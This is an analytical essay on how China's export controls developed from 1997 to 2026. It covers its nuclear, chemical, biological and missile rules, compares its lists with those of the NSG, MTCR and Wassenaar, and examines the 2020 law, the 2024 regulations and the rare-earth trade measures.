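The Clinton administration required new export rules before it would put the agreement into effect. China issued the nuclear regulations on 10 September 1997, the month before President Jiang Zemin met Clinton in Washington. It also promised to publish dual-use rules by mid-1998 and to halt its nuclear cooperation with Iran, where it had cancelled plans for a uranium conversion plant. Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998. China issued the dual-use rules on 10 June, shortly before Clinton travelled there.

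Clinton had therefore signed before China delivered the dual-use rules, but China still met its deadline. By contrast, China took 21 months to publish the missile list it had promised in November 2000.

Part of the reason may be that China had to give up less in the nuclear bargain. The missile talks had become tied to American arms sales to Taiwan. The trade in specialised nuclear goods was also small, and only a few state companies were allowed to take part. Chinese officials said that by mid-1998 they had processed only two export licences for nuclear materials, one of them for heavy water to Japan. Since Washington did not make NSG membership a condition, China could meet American terms without ending reactor sales to Pakistan.

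### Joining the NSG

In March 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) still listed China as outside the NSG, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). China had long criticised such groups as discriminatory. Medeiros finds that Chinese officials gradually came to see non-proliferation as serving China's own security, especially after the attacks of September 2001. He takes China's entry into the NSG in 2004 as evidence of this change.

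China had already copied the lists, so it had little left to change in the scope of its controls. It was harder to accept full-scope safeguards, which would limit future sales to Pakistan. In May 2004, while its application was pending, China agreed to build a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* (2005) notes that the agreement predated China's membership and that the reactor would be under IAEA safeguards. Critics still objected to supplying a country whose weak controls had allowed the network of A. Q. Khan, the head of its enrichment programme, to spread nuclear technology.

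The dispute widened in April 2005, when Premier Wen Jiabao visited Pakistan and Pakistani officials said China wanted to build more reactors there. The Arms Control Association judged that new sales would violate the NSG's guidelines. But in July the United States agreed to provide civilian nuclear assistance to India, which was also outside the NPT. Washington would have to explain why India deserved an exception and Pakistan did not. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, arguing that its earlier cooperation agreement covered them.

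China wrote full-scope safeguards into its regulations in 2006, two years after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership thus led it to formally accept the guideline it had left out in 1997. The change had much less effect on trade with Pakistan, its main customer, because China treated that trade as an existing commitment.

The order of events suggests that copying the lists helped China get into the NSG, since members could compare its laws with their own. But copying was not enough to get China into the MTCR, where its application failed in the same year, or into the Australia Group, whose lists it had copied almost completely.

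### Chemicals and biological agents

China's first detailed chemical export rules came from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its parties to control trade in the chemicals on its three lists, called schedules. China signed the convention in January 1993 and issued regulations covering these chemicals in December 1995. Parts of the regulations were vague, so the government added more detailed rules in March 1997. China ratified the convention the following month.

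The Australia Group controls additional chemicals that can be used as weapon ingredients, along with production equipment. China had criticised the group for years as a cartel, but around the time of Clinton's visit in June 1998 it added ten of the group's chemicals to its own control list. According to Cupitt and Murayama, the office that implemented the convention probably took part in this decision, although the convention did not require the additions.

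In October 2002, the month of Jiang's visit to Texas, China issued new regulations on chemicals and related equipment. The Arms Control Association found that they covered everything on the Australia Group's equipment and technology list, as well as 20 possible weapons ingredients. Medeiros puts the number of chemicals China added that year at ten in one note and "dozens" in another. The regulations also barred exporters from supplying any item, listed or not, if they knew or should have known that the buyer would use it directly in a weapons programme.

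*Bridging the gap* (Huang 2012) describes how the new rules left China with two systems for controlling chemical exports. The convention's implementation office reviewed exports of the treaty chemicals and the ten added in 1998, while the trade ministry handled those added in 2002. A company exporting two ingredients for the same weapon might therefore have to apply to both offices.

China also published its first specific controls on dual-use biological goods in October 2002, with a list identical to the Australia Group's. The Biological Weapons Convention, which China had joined in 1984, forbids helping anyone acquire biological weapons but contains no list of goods for governments to license.

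### Did explicit treaties make the difference?

Medeiros concludes that the more specific a treaty was about export controls, the more readily China adopted them. The dates broadly support this.

| Source of the controls | China's commitment | Specific export controls required? | Public Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993 | Yes | 1995 |
| NPT | Joined 1992 | No | 1997, for nuclear equipment |
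| Biological Weapons Convention | Joined 1984 | No | 2002 |
| NSG dual-use list | None until 2004 | No treaty | 1998 |
| Australia Group lists | None | No treaty | 1998 in part, 2002 for most of the rest |

China issued export rules less than three years after signing the chemical treaty, more than five years after joining the NPT and almost eighteen years after joining the biological treaty. The last figure overstates the contrast, because in 1984, when China joined the biological treaty, it had no system for licensing sensitive exports under any treaty. The biological rules still took nine years if counted from 1993, when China signed the chemical treaty.

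Unlike the biological convention, the chemical convention also has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which had carried out nine routine inspections in China by the time of Cupitt and Murayama's study. China may have responded to the prospect of outside scrutiny as well as to the precise wording of its obligations, but three treaties are too few to separate these explanations.

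The dual-use nuclear rules are the clearest exception to Medeiros's pattern. No treaty required China to adopt the NSG's dual-use list, yet it did so four years before it published comparable rules for biological goods. China also went beyond its treaty obligations by controlling the ten Australia Group chemicals. It took both steps in June 1998, just before a summit, and the nuclear rules were part of an explicit bargain.

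Cupitt and Murayama's account fits these cases better. They found China willing to build fairly compatible controls where a treaty applied, and to go further on nuclear goods when it could gain from a bargain with the United States. Medeiros also gives American pressure an important role, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. A specific treaty seems to have been enough for China to adopt controls, but China also copied lists without one when the United States offered something it wanted.

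### The cost of copying a list whole

Chinese officials could copy a foreign list quickly because the technical work behind it was already done. Cupitt and Murayama heard from several sources that the nuclear authorities had issued their lists with little direct input from industry. They also found little evidence of wide consultation within the government. The officials may simply have made the lists match those of the Zangger Committee and the NSG.

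This approach could overlook ordinary trade in listed goods. A Chinese expert told Jonathan Davis of the University of Georgia that the government had adopted an entire international list without asking companies for comments. The list covered aluminium tubing above a certain diameter, and officials did not know that many small Chinese companies exported such tubing for fireworks, soldering and other ordinary uses. *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2005), an Arms Control Wonk blog post by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quotes this account from Davis's study.

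Most other countries exported very little of this tubing, so the control barely affected them. In China, each export now needed its own licence. The small companies depended on selling large volumes and could not afford full-time staff for applications. Lewis had heard the same account from someone who said that China had "many small fireworks companies".

The passage does not name the list, but it may be the NSG's dual-use list, because strong aluminium tubes can serve as centrifuge rotors. Whichever list it was, the regime's members had set the threshold to suit their own trade, and China, as a non-member, was in no position to ask for a different one. Membership would have helped only if Chinese officials had first asked their own companies what they exported.

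China may also have eased the burden without changing the list. In 2009 it introduced general permits for dual-use goods, which let exporters with good records obtain licences in batches instead of applying for each one separately.

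## China's 2002 missile export regulations compared with the MTCR

China's nuclear control lists matched those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group almost entry for entry, but its missile list followed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) more loosely. The guidelines differed more than the lists because China's regulations left out the MTCR's strong presumption of denial for complete missiles and their major subsystems.

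Premier Zhu Rongji signed the regulations, State Council Decree 361, on Thursday 22 August 2002, and they took effect that day. Xinhua, the state news agency, released the text on Sunday as *Full Text of China's Regulations on Export Control of Missiles* (2002), as Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, was arriving in Beijing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Sets Regulations for Technology Exports*, he was there for a 48-hour visit to prepare for the October summit between Presidents Jiang Zemin and George W. Bush.

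Five days later, reporters asked the foreign ministry's arms control chief, Liu Jieyi, about the timing (transcript in Liu 2002, *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles*). He replied that China had issued the rules when they were ready, and that the long delay since its promise of November 2000 reflected the technical detail in the list. The list is detailed, but China had also issued its nuclear rules shortly before the summits of 1997 and 1998, so the timing was probably deliberate.

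The US government welcomed the rules cautiously. The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, called them a "potentially important step" (Gordon 2002, *China Issues Missile Export Controls*). He added that the "real measure" would be how effectively China enforced them and whether problematic exports fell. Armitage said the two sides needed further discussions, and the US sanctions of September 2001 stayed in place.

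### From registration to customs

The China Atomic Energy Agency's English version of the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Export Control of Missiles* contains all 24 articles and the control list. Part I of the list covers complete missiles and equipment designed for them, and Part II covers dual-use items such as gyroscopes, propellant chemicals and test equipment. Exports of Part II items to civilian buyers went through the trade ministry. Exports of Part I items, and of Part II items for military use, went through the separate system for arms exports.

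Article 2 defined exports to include gifts, exhibitions, scientific cooperation, technical assistance and services as well as sales. This breadth mattered because China had by then largely stopped selling complete ballistic missiles. *Chinese Missile Technology Control*, a Danish policy brief (Rasmussen 2007), reports that China's sales since the mid-1990s had consisted of dual-use technology and technical help for other countries' missile production.

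A company that wanted to sell a Part II item to a civilian buyer first had to register with the trade ministry, MOFTEC, which set out the conditions that November in its *Measures of The People's Republic of China for The Administration* (2002). The company needed a general import and export qualification and no penalties for illegal business in the previous three years. It also had to understand the performance and main uses of the goods, and to have a department responsible for exports and after-sales service. The ministry decided within ten working days, and a registration lasted three years.

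Registration did not authorise any particular sale. For each export the company applied for a licence, submitting:

- the identities of its legal representative, its chief managers and the people handling the deal;
- a copy of the contract;
- the technical specifications;
- certificates naming the end user and the end use;
- the buyer's guarantee under Article 6 that it would use the goods only for the declared purpose, and would not pass them to anyone else without the Chinese government's consent.

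The ministry then had 45 working days to approve or refuse the application, alone or with other departments and the military. The decree did not name the foreign ministry among the reviewers, although Liu said it would take part. Kan listed the roles of the trade and foreign ministries among the questions the regulations left open.

Chinese officials told Medeiros that, in practice, reviewers sorted applications into approvals, refusals and uncertain cases. They sent the uncertain ones to other ministries or technical experts, and could ask a Chinese embassy to investigate the buyer.

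If an export would have a "significant impact" on state security or on social and public interests, Article 11 required the trade ministry to refer the case to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The 45-day limit did not apply to these cases. Officials told Medeiros that disagreements between ministries seldom rose above department heads, so these two bodies probably saw few cases.

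After approving an export, the ministry issued a licence and notified customs. Li, a Chinese arms control scholar, writes in a later account, *Export Control Practice in China*, that customs officers compare the goods with the names and barcodes on the licence. A company that wanted to change the goods had to return its licence and apply again. Under Article 15, the ministry had to suspend or revoke a licence if the buyer broke its guarantee or a risk of missile proliferation arose.

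Exporting without a licence could lead to prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operations or divulging state secrets. In less serious cases, the ministry could confiscate the company's illegal income and fine it between one and five times that amount. It could also suspend or revoke the company's right to trade abroad.

A company that obtained a licence by fraud faced lighter penalties than one that exported without a licence. For fraud, the ministry could confiscate the illegal income and fine the company up to the same amount. On an illegal income of $100,000, the maximum fine was therefore $100,000, compared with $500,000 for exporting without a licence. This leniency was odd because a licensing system relies on honest end-user certificates.

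The decree contained no exemption for existing contracts. Earlier that year Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had told China to stop treating contracts signed before November 2000 as exempt from its missile promise. When a reporter raised this dispute, Liu said that every relevant export now needed a licence and that contracts were not "something relevant". On paper, this was stricter than China's later position on nuclear reactors for Pakistan, which it defended as part of an earlier agreement.

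### Missiles and military buyers

A different office, the Commission on Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND), handled arms exports, the most sensitive category. Only designated companies could apply. Medeiros counted nine such companies, including China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation and the arms maker NORINCO.

Under rules revised in late 2002, a company first submitted a proposal to COSTIND. If COSTIND approved it, the company could sign a contract, which COSTIND then reviewed within 20 days. The company then applied for an export licence, which took up to ten days. "Important" exports also needed approval from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, but the rules did not define "important".

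COSTIND was also responsible for promoting the defence industry, which Medeiros saw as a direct conflict with its duty to review missile exports. COSTIND itself decided whether a sale raised foreign policy questions that the foreign ministry should consider. It reviewed sales of complete missiles even though it represented their manufacturers, while a ministry with no special interest in missile sales reviewed the sale of a gyroscope to a civilian buyer.

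### The catch-all clause

Article 16 also required a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knew or should have known that the buyer would use the item directly in a programme to develop missiles covered by the list. Article 17 let the government impose temporary controls on other unlisted goods.

China's regulations included a catch-all control in 2002, a year before the MTCR began requiring its members to have one. The words "should know" also prevented a company from defending itself by saying that it had not asked how its goods would be used.

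Two other phrases narrowed the clause. It applied only if the buyer would use the item "directly" in the missile programme, which might not cover a machine tool that made other machine tools. The programme also had to involve missiles on China's list, which were those able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. A company could therefore supply unlisted parts for a missile with a lighter payload without triggering Article 16, even if it knew that the buyer wanted to arm the missile with chemical weapons. The MTCR's presumption of denial applies to listed goods for missiles of any size intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

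Woodrow, a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, argued in *Beijing's Missile Controls* that because the clause now required the state to approve every export to a missile programme, any such export would count as a sale by the state. The United States could then impose sanctions on China itself and not only on its companies.

This argument is too broad, because a company can still break the law without its government's knowledge, but it holds for any export that China licensed. In the 1996 ring magnet case, China avoided US sanctions because Washington found no proof that Chinese leaders knew of the sale. China would find it much harder to use that defence for an export its trade ministry had licensed.

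### How the lists compare

Liu said that China had drawn "heavily" on international experience, including the MTCR, but had arranged its list differently. He added that China's list included items missing from the MTCR's list and left out a "very limited number" of items that were on it.

The table compares several entries with the June 1996 edition of the MTCR's annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with the 1993 guidelines in *Missile Technology Control Regime*. Some of the differences may come from later editions of the annex.

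| Item | MTCR annex, June 1996 | China's list, August 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete missiles, rockets and drones | At least 500 kg over 300 km; a separate entry for a 300 km range with any payload | At least 500 kg over 300 km only |
| Solid-fuel rocket motors | Total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds | Same |
| Liquid-fuel rocket engines | Same total impulse as for solid fuel | Thrust of at least 90 kN, storable propellants only |
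| Guidance sets | Error of no more than 3.33% of the range | Error of no more than 10 km for ballistic missiles with a 300 km range |
| Gyroscopes | Drift below 0.5° an hour, or able to work above 100 g | Drift below 0.5° an hour |
| Composite materials | Minimum strength and stiffness for their weight | Same figures |
| Maraging steel, a very strong nickel steel | Thin sheet, plate and tubing | No entry |
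| Vibration test systems | Force of at least 50 kN | Force of at least 100 kN |
| Wind tunnels | Mach 0.9 and above | Mach 1.4 to 15, except teaching and very small tunnels |

China's entry for the largest missiles is almost a direct copy of the one in the MTCR annex. China also copied many of the annex's definitions and some of its most technical entries. For example, both lists cover presses that reach 69 megapascals and 600 °C in a chamber at least 254 mm wide.

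However, China did not copy the annex's instruction to consider the trade-off between a missile's payload and its range. Whether to account for that trade-off had been the central question in the dispute over the M-11. The decree covered missiles that "can be used to deliver" 500 kg over 300 km. This wording allows for the trade-off, which China had accepted in its 1994 joint statement with the United States, but an official reading only the decree would not have seen it stated.

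China's list also had no equivalent of the MTCR's Item 19, which covers rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km and a payload below 500 kg. The gap matters because a small warhead is enough for many chemical or biological weapons. China's separate arms export list, issued later that year, included rockets and missiles, so an armed missile of this kind would still have needed approval. The gap was more serious for unarmed research rockets and reconnaissance drones, which a buyer could convert into weapons.

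For liquid-fuel engines, the MTCR sets its threshold by total impulse, which is thrust multiplied by burn time, while China's list used a thrust threshold of 90 kN. An engine with a thrust of 50 kN that burns for 60 seconds has a total impulse of 3 million newton-seconds, almost three times the MTCR's threshold, so the MTCR puts it in Category I. China's list did not cover it as a separate engine because its thrust was too low. The list also covered only engines that use storable propellants, which excluded those that run on very cold propellants such as liquid oxygen.

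China's regulations and the MTCR define controlled guidance sets differently. The MTCR sets the error threshold as a percentage of the missile's range, so it rises from 10 km at a range of 300 km to about 33 km at 1,000 km. The MTCR annex gives the 300 km figure as an example, but China's drafters made it the rule. This left it unclear how an exporter should classify a guidance set for a longer-range missile.

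The vibration test bench in the earlier licensing example would also have been treated differently in China. A bench with a force of 60 kN could need a licence in an MTCR country, but it was below China's threshold. China's wind tunnel entry was also narrower than the MTCR's, though it did cover the hypersonic tunnel that, according to a newspaper report cited by Kan, China had planned to build in Libya for missile design.

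Liu said items were omitted because China did not have them, because they had "never come into the picture", or because its experts did not know exactly what they were. These reasons could explain the missing propellant additives, of which the annex lists more than a dozen. They are less convincing for complete rockets and drones, or for maraging steel and flow-forming machines, which manufacturers use to make rocket motor cases. The steel and machines can also be used to make centrifuges, so China's nuclear list may have covered some of them.

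Liu correctly claimed that China's list was wider than the MTCR's in places. It included triethylamine, which helps ignite propellant, and the liquid fuel mixed amine. The 1996 annex lists neither. China's powdered metal fuels included titanium, uranium, zinc and cerium, which are not in the annex's entry for such fuels, but left out beryllium, which is in that entry.

Other entries were wider because China had copied the main text without the notes. The annex covers "lightweight" jet engines that are "small and fuel efficient", and a note adds figures for thrust and fuel consumption. China copied the adjectives but not the figures, so an exporter could not tell from the list whether its engine was small enough to count. The annex also exempts accelerometers built for use in oil wells during drilling. China's entry had no such exemption, so a Chinese company needed a licence to export a drilling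 sensor if it was precise enough, even though an MTCR country could leave the same sensor uncontrolled.

Liu told reporters that China's rules were stricter than the MTCR's. Some entries were stricter, such as the one on zinc powder, but they do not make up for the entries that were narrower than the MTCR's, which included complete delivery systems and rocket engines.

### Later changes to the MTCR list

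Unlike a declared adherent, China did not promise to follow later changes to the annex, and the decree did not mention the MTCR. Under Article 23, the trade ministry could amend the list together with other departments, after approval by the State Council and the Central Military Commission. Each change agreed by the MTCR's members therefore needed a new Chinese decision to take effect in China, and there was no deadline for making one.

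At least one entry in the 2002 list has no counterpart in the MTCR's 1996 annex. It describes a stainless steel with added titanium by its chromium and nickel content, its crystal structure and the dimensions of its bars, sheets and tubes. The format closely resembles the MTCR's own, so China's drafters probably took the entry from an amendment made after 1996. If so, they combined newer entries with older or simplified ones.

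China later narrowed the gap with the MTCR. According to Huang, its lists had broadened since 2004 to include most of the regimes' standards, and from January 2010 a single index of goods needing permits covered dual-use missile items along with nuclear, chemical and biological ones. This is evidence of a general trend, but it does not show which MTCR amendments China adopted or how long it took to adopt each one.

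Rasmussen reports that a 2005 Chinese government white paper described the country's nuclear list as in accordance with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, and its chemical and biological lists as "basically the same" as the Australia Group's. It described the missile list as conforming only "by and large" with the MTCR's annex. Even so, the MTCR representatives who held talks with China from 2004 were largely satisfied with the missile list, so its differences from the annex were not the main obstacle to China's membership.

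### What China left out of the guidelines

The MTCR divides its annex by sensitivity and applies a strong presumption of denial to every Category I item. China divided its list by type of goods. Part I included all the main Category I items, but also rocket motor cases, vehicles for transporting and launching missiles, and radar-absorbing coatings, all of which the MTCR places in Category II. Putting an item in Part I determined which office reviewed the export and which companies could apply, but did not make approval less likely.

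The decree contained no presumption of denial for any item, meaning it did not instruct officials to refuse an export unless there was an exceptional reason to approve it. Article 3 called for "strict control", and the later articles set out who would decide, but not how. Huang writes that the regulations follow the MTCR's "presumption of denial" approach because exporters need specific approval, but every licensing system requires approval.

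When a reporter said that the United States wanted China to ban some exports outright, Liu answered that the MTCR was "a control regime, not a prohibition regime" and that it prohibited no item. He was nearly right about complete missiles, which members may export in rare cases, but wrong about the factories that make them. The MTCR's guidelines rule out any transfer of Category I production facilities "until further notice", while China's Part I listed the same facilities as goods that could receive a licence.

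The decree also did not write into law China's 1994 promise not to export ground-to-ground missiles of this class. If a Chinese company had applied to export such a missile, the sale would have broken a political commitment, but no law would have banned it.

Unlike the MTCR's guidelines, the decree listed no factors for officials to weigh. Its test of state security and public interests determined only whether a case went to the State Council and the Central Military Commission.

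China published its criteria in late 2003, more than a year after the decree. According to Medeiros, officials had to consider:

- China's non-proliferation obligations;
- its national security, public interests and foreign policy interests;
- the security situation in the recipient's region;
- the recipient's weapons programmes and the risk of re-export;
- UN sanctions and links to terrorism;
- the end user's circumstances.

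The factors in China's regulations overlapped considerably with the MTCR's. But they also allowed officials to weigh the diplomatic value of a sale against its risks, and Medeiros could not establish how rigorously officials applied the factors. MTCR members also pursue foreign policy through their exports, and each makes its own licensing decisions, but they all start by presuming that Category I exports will be refused.

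China's rules also differed on assurances. The MTCR would require a promise from the recipient's government, but for civilian sales China required one only from the buyer. Article 6 also did not mention copying, a significant omission for sales to countries such as Iran and Pakistan, which wanted to make missiles themselves. For arms exports, according to Liu, China did require documents from the recipient country.

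### One gyroscope, two decisions

Suppose an Iranian engineering firm wants 20 gyroscopes with a drift of 0.3° an hour and says it will use them to survey oil wells. Both lists cover these gyroscopes because their drift is below 0.5° an hour. A company in China or an MTCR country would need a licence to export them.

In the MTCR country, the gyroscopes belong to Category II, so officials consider the sale individually. They examine Iran's missile programme, how useful the gyroscopes would be to it and the firm's record. If another member has refused the same order, the regime's no-undercut policy also applies. If intelligence linked the firm to a missile factory, officials would probably conclude that the gyroscopes were meant for missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and the strong presumption of denial would apply. Even without such intelligence, they would need an assurance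 from the Iranian government, since gyroscopes this precise could help guide a missile. They might still approve the sale if the evidence of civilian use was good.

The Chinese company sends the trade ministry its contract, the specifications, the end-user certificate and the Iranian firm's guarantee. The ministry's officials don't receive the notices of refused exports that MTCR members share with each other. If they have doubts, they can consult the foreign ministry or ask the embassy in Tehran to visit the firm. They may discover the missile connection and refuse the licence, but if the papers are in order and the visit reveals nothing, no rule requires them to obtain a promise from the Iranian government. They can lawfully approve the sale within nine weeks. If the firm then passes the gyroscopes to the missile factory, the ministry must suspend or revoke the licence, but the goods are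 already in Iran.

The difference grows if the firm orders a complete guidance set accurate to within 5 km on a ballistic missile with a 300 km range. Both lists also cover this. In the MTCR country it is a Category I item, so officials start from a strong presumption of denial even if the firm says it will use the set for a space rocket. In China it is a Part I item, so a designated arms company submits the proposal to COSTIND, which can approve it if the sale suits Chinese policy.

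## China's partial match with the Wassenaar lists

China followed the Wassenaar Arrangement less closely than it followed the other three regimes. Its 2002 arms export list covered most of the weapons on Wassenaar's list but described them more vaguely, and China adopted only parts of Wassenaar's separate list of dual-use goods. The control system China has built since 2020 is much more precise, but China also uses it for purposes that have little to do with proliferation.

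### The arms rules of 1997 and 2002

China's controls on conventional arms began with regulations issued in October 1997. They defined arms exports as the "export for trade" of equipment, production facilities, materials, technology and services for military purposes. China published no list of the goods covered, so companies and officials had to decide for themselves what counted as military. As worded, the regulations also did not cover weapons that China gave away as aid, whereas the later missile decree covered gifts.

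China revised its arms export rules on 15 October 2002. The State Council's revised *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Arms Export* (2002) required the government to publish a list of controlled arms, which it did a month later. According to its preface, the *List of Military Products Export Administration of the People's Republic of China* (2002) has 14 categories, from light weapons and artillery to training equipment, with a last category for "other products". Each category has subcategories and notes on technical terms.

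The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) has 22 items that fill more than 30 pages, plus several pages of definitions. Wassenaar publishes it as a separate document to help other countries write their own lists, so China could have copied it as closely as it copied the nuclear lists.

Analysts disagree about how closely China's controls matched Wassenaar's. The Arms Control Association found that China's list included most of Wassenaar's items but used "far broader categories and vaguer definitions". Huang called the Chinese controls "almost identical" to Wassenaar's munitions list. Both can be right if Huang was judging which weapons the list covers and the Arms Control Association was judging how precisely it describes them. A list with a category for "other products" covers almost any weapon, but exporters can't tell from it where control begins.

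The Arms Control Association warned that Chinese companies could exploit the vagueness of China's list to escape responsibility for some transfers. Suppose a company makes a thermal camera that hunters use but a soldier could also fix to a rifle. A precise list would set a technical limit, such as a resolution, above which every such camera needs a licence. In Huang's summary of China's list, the nearest category covers military electronics, along with optical, aiming, range-finding and guidance devices. That could be read to include every pair of binoculars, or only equipment built to an army's order.

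The company has good reason to read the list narrowly. If the camera is a military product, only an authorised arms trading company may export it, and any other exporter risks a fine of up to five times its illegal income. If the camera is a civilian product, the arms regulations do not apply, and they have no catch-all clause for unlisted goods. If a foreign government later finds the cameras on a battlefield, the company can say that the list did not clearly require it to apply.

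Officials can also use a list's vague wording to stop a sale they dislike. But COSTIND, the commission that reviewed arms exports, also had to promote the defence industry, so it had little reason to read the list broadly.

The regulations' guidelines were just as open to interpretation. Arms exports had to serve the recipient's "just self-defence", do no harm to regional or world peace, and not interfere in the recipient's internal affairs. None of these principles gives officials a measurable standard, and the third may discourage them from asking how a government treats its own people. Hard cases therefore depended on political judgement. Huang cites China's 2008 cancellation of an arms deal with Zimbabwe as a disputed case in which the military did not get its way.

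### How much of the dual-use list China adopted

Wassenaar's dual-use list covers civilian technology that modern armies depend on, including electronics, computers, sensors and lasers. China adopted much less of this list than of the munitions list. In November 1998 it issued controls on 183 dual-use technologies, and a 2002 amendment added what Huang describes only as "parts" of Wassenaar's core list. In 2012, Huang wrote that China still needed a more comprehensive list. Chinese officials said then that a new one would appear late that year.

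China's dual-use licensing catalogue for 2021, the *两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录*, relied on separate regulations for nuclear, missile, biological and chemical goods, along with rules on drug precursors and radioactive materials. It still cited no general regulation for goods that could help make conventional weapons, although it left room for items that the government controlled individually.

This left a large area of trade without a licensing requirement. In 2005, for example, a Chinese company could generally sell an industrial laser to a foreign tank factory without a licence, unless the laser was precise or powerful enough to appear on one of the other lists. The catch-all clauses of 2002 would not have applied, because they covered only weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them.

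China's reasons for copying so little are less well documented. No treaty required it to adopt the Wassenaar list, and the United States had bargained mainly over missiles and nuclear goods. Controls on electronics and machinery would also have affected far more companies than controls on centrifuge parts. Chinese officials told Huang privately that their arms controls already roughly matched international practice and that they had little to gain from joining Wassenaar. They also thought admission unlikely while the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) kept China out.

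### The 2020 law and the 2024 regulations

China brought its scattered rules together under the Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020. The law covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear goods, and anything else related to China's "national security and interests" or its non-proliferation obligations. It also applies to foreign companies that re-export Chinese goods.

Four years later, the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024) replaced the separate regulations on dual-use nuclear, missile, biological and chemical goods. It kept much of the procedure in the 2002 missile rules, including the documents required, the limit of 45 working days for reviewing applications and the referral of the most sensitive cases to the State Council.

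Some changes made the system easier to use. Companies with a compliance programme and regular customers can apply for a general licence, which lasts up to three years and covers repeated exports. Officials may also consult companies when revising the control list, though the regulations do not require it. Such consultation might have spared the small exporters of aluminium tubing who suffered when China copied an earlier list in full.

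Two other provisions give the government powers that reach well beyond the regimes' lists:

- Article 12 allows temporary controls on any unlisted item for up to two years. The government can extend them twice, for a total of six years, before it must drop the control or add the item to the list.
- Article 13 allows a ban on exporting particular items, either altogether or to a named country, organisation or person.

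The government can use either power to meet its non-proliferation obligations or to protect China's "national security and national interests". The same article can therefore be the legal basis for both a ban on selling missile parts to a country under UN sanctions and a ban imposed in a trade dispute.

### What the unified list kept and added

The control list that accompanies the 2024 regulations covers about 700 items. MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, compiled it by merging the lists attached to the older regulations with more than ten separate notices. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the list's five-character codes resemble those used by the United States and the European Union, which makes the lists easier to compare.

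In China's control list, a precise gyroscope has the code 7A102. The 7 stands for navigation and avionics, and the A for equipment and components. The third character, 1, means the item is controlled because it could help deliver weapons of mass destruction. The last two digits are the entry's sequence number. In the EU's system, the third character instead shows which regime an entry comes from.

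These digits allow an estimate of how much of the list serves each purpose. The table shows the code counts for an early-2025 version, MOFCOM's *中华人民共和国两用物项出口管制清单*.

| Reason for control | Codes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 79 | Maraging steel |
| Delivery of weapons of mass destruction | 49 | Precise gyroscopes |
| Conventional weapons | 27 | Gallium |
| Other national security reasons | 13 | Dredgers |
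| Chemical and biological weapons | 11 | Dangerous viruses |
| Temporary control | 2 | Some drones |
| Controlled chemicals | 1 | Chemicals under a separate Chinese regulation |

About three-quarters of the 182 codes concern weapons of mass destruction or their delivery. The count is only a rough guide, since one code may cover a single chemical or dozens of machines. MOFCOM also files an item with several uses under its main use, so some machine tools that Wassenaar controls appear under a nuclear code.

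China kept the peculiarities of many 2002 entries. The gyroscope entry still has a drift limit of 0.5° an hour. The wind tunnel entry still starts at Mach 1.4, well above the MTCR's threshold, and the propellant entry still includes zinc and cerium powder but not beryllium. The missile entries still relate to systems that can carry at least 500 kg over 300 km. However, MOFCOM added a definition of range as the distance the design can fly with full tanks, whatever operating limits apply. This is closer to the "inherent capability" test China accepted in 1994.

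China's conventional weapons entries include subjects that Wassenaar covers, such as encryption equipment, powerful computers, drones and tooling for jet engines. SIPRI concludes that the recent reforms brought China's lists closer to those of Wassenaar and the other regimes. But the match is still partial, with no entries in China's list under the heading for equipment that makes or tests electronics, where Wassenaar lists chip-making machines.

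Ten of the 27 conventional weapons codes cover gallium, germanium, antimony, indium, bismuth and tellurium, or technology for producing them. The regimes also control some critical minerals, but only above technical thresholds, such as a given purity. SIPRI found that China's controls go beyond those thresholds and extend to materials that other countries do not usually consider dual-use. The 13 codes for "other national security" reasons also appear to be mostly China's own additions. They cover items such as high-pressure water cannon, presses for making synthetic diamonds and moulds for spacesuit visors.

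### Rare earths and the trade truce

In October 2025 China announced new controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. It added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to its controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that the measures also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A factory in Vietnam that used Chinese material to make a controlled magnet for a customer in Germany could need China's permission for the sale.

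The 2002 missile rules already required China's consent for onward transfers. The rare-earth measures applied the same principle to ordinary industrial trade between other countries, while China and the United States were fighting over tariffs.

China suspended the October measures for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping reached a trade deal. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, until 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China's April 2025 controls remain in force. They require a licence for each export of seven other rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets.

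China has treated gallium similarly. In December 2024, the month the new dual-use regulations took effect, it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It suspended that ban in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (Wang, 2026).

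The timing suggests both measures served mainly as leverage, since a trade deal does not change the risk that a foreign army will use Chinese gallium or rare earths in a weapon. But security was probably a real concern too. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China kept its ban on dual-use exports to US military users while it suspended the wider ban.

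*Understanding China's Export Controls* (Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, 2026) argues that China built its export control framework in response to American controls, and that the framework's main purpose is deterrence and coercion in economic warfare. This describes China's mineral controls better than its control list as a whole, most of which still concerns weapons of mass destruction. China was not the first to use export controls this way. SIPRI notes that the United States openly uses its controls to preserve its technological lead, and that it applied them to re-exports by foreign companies before China did.

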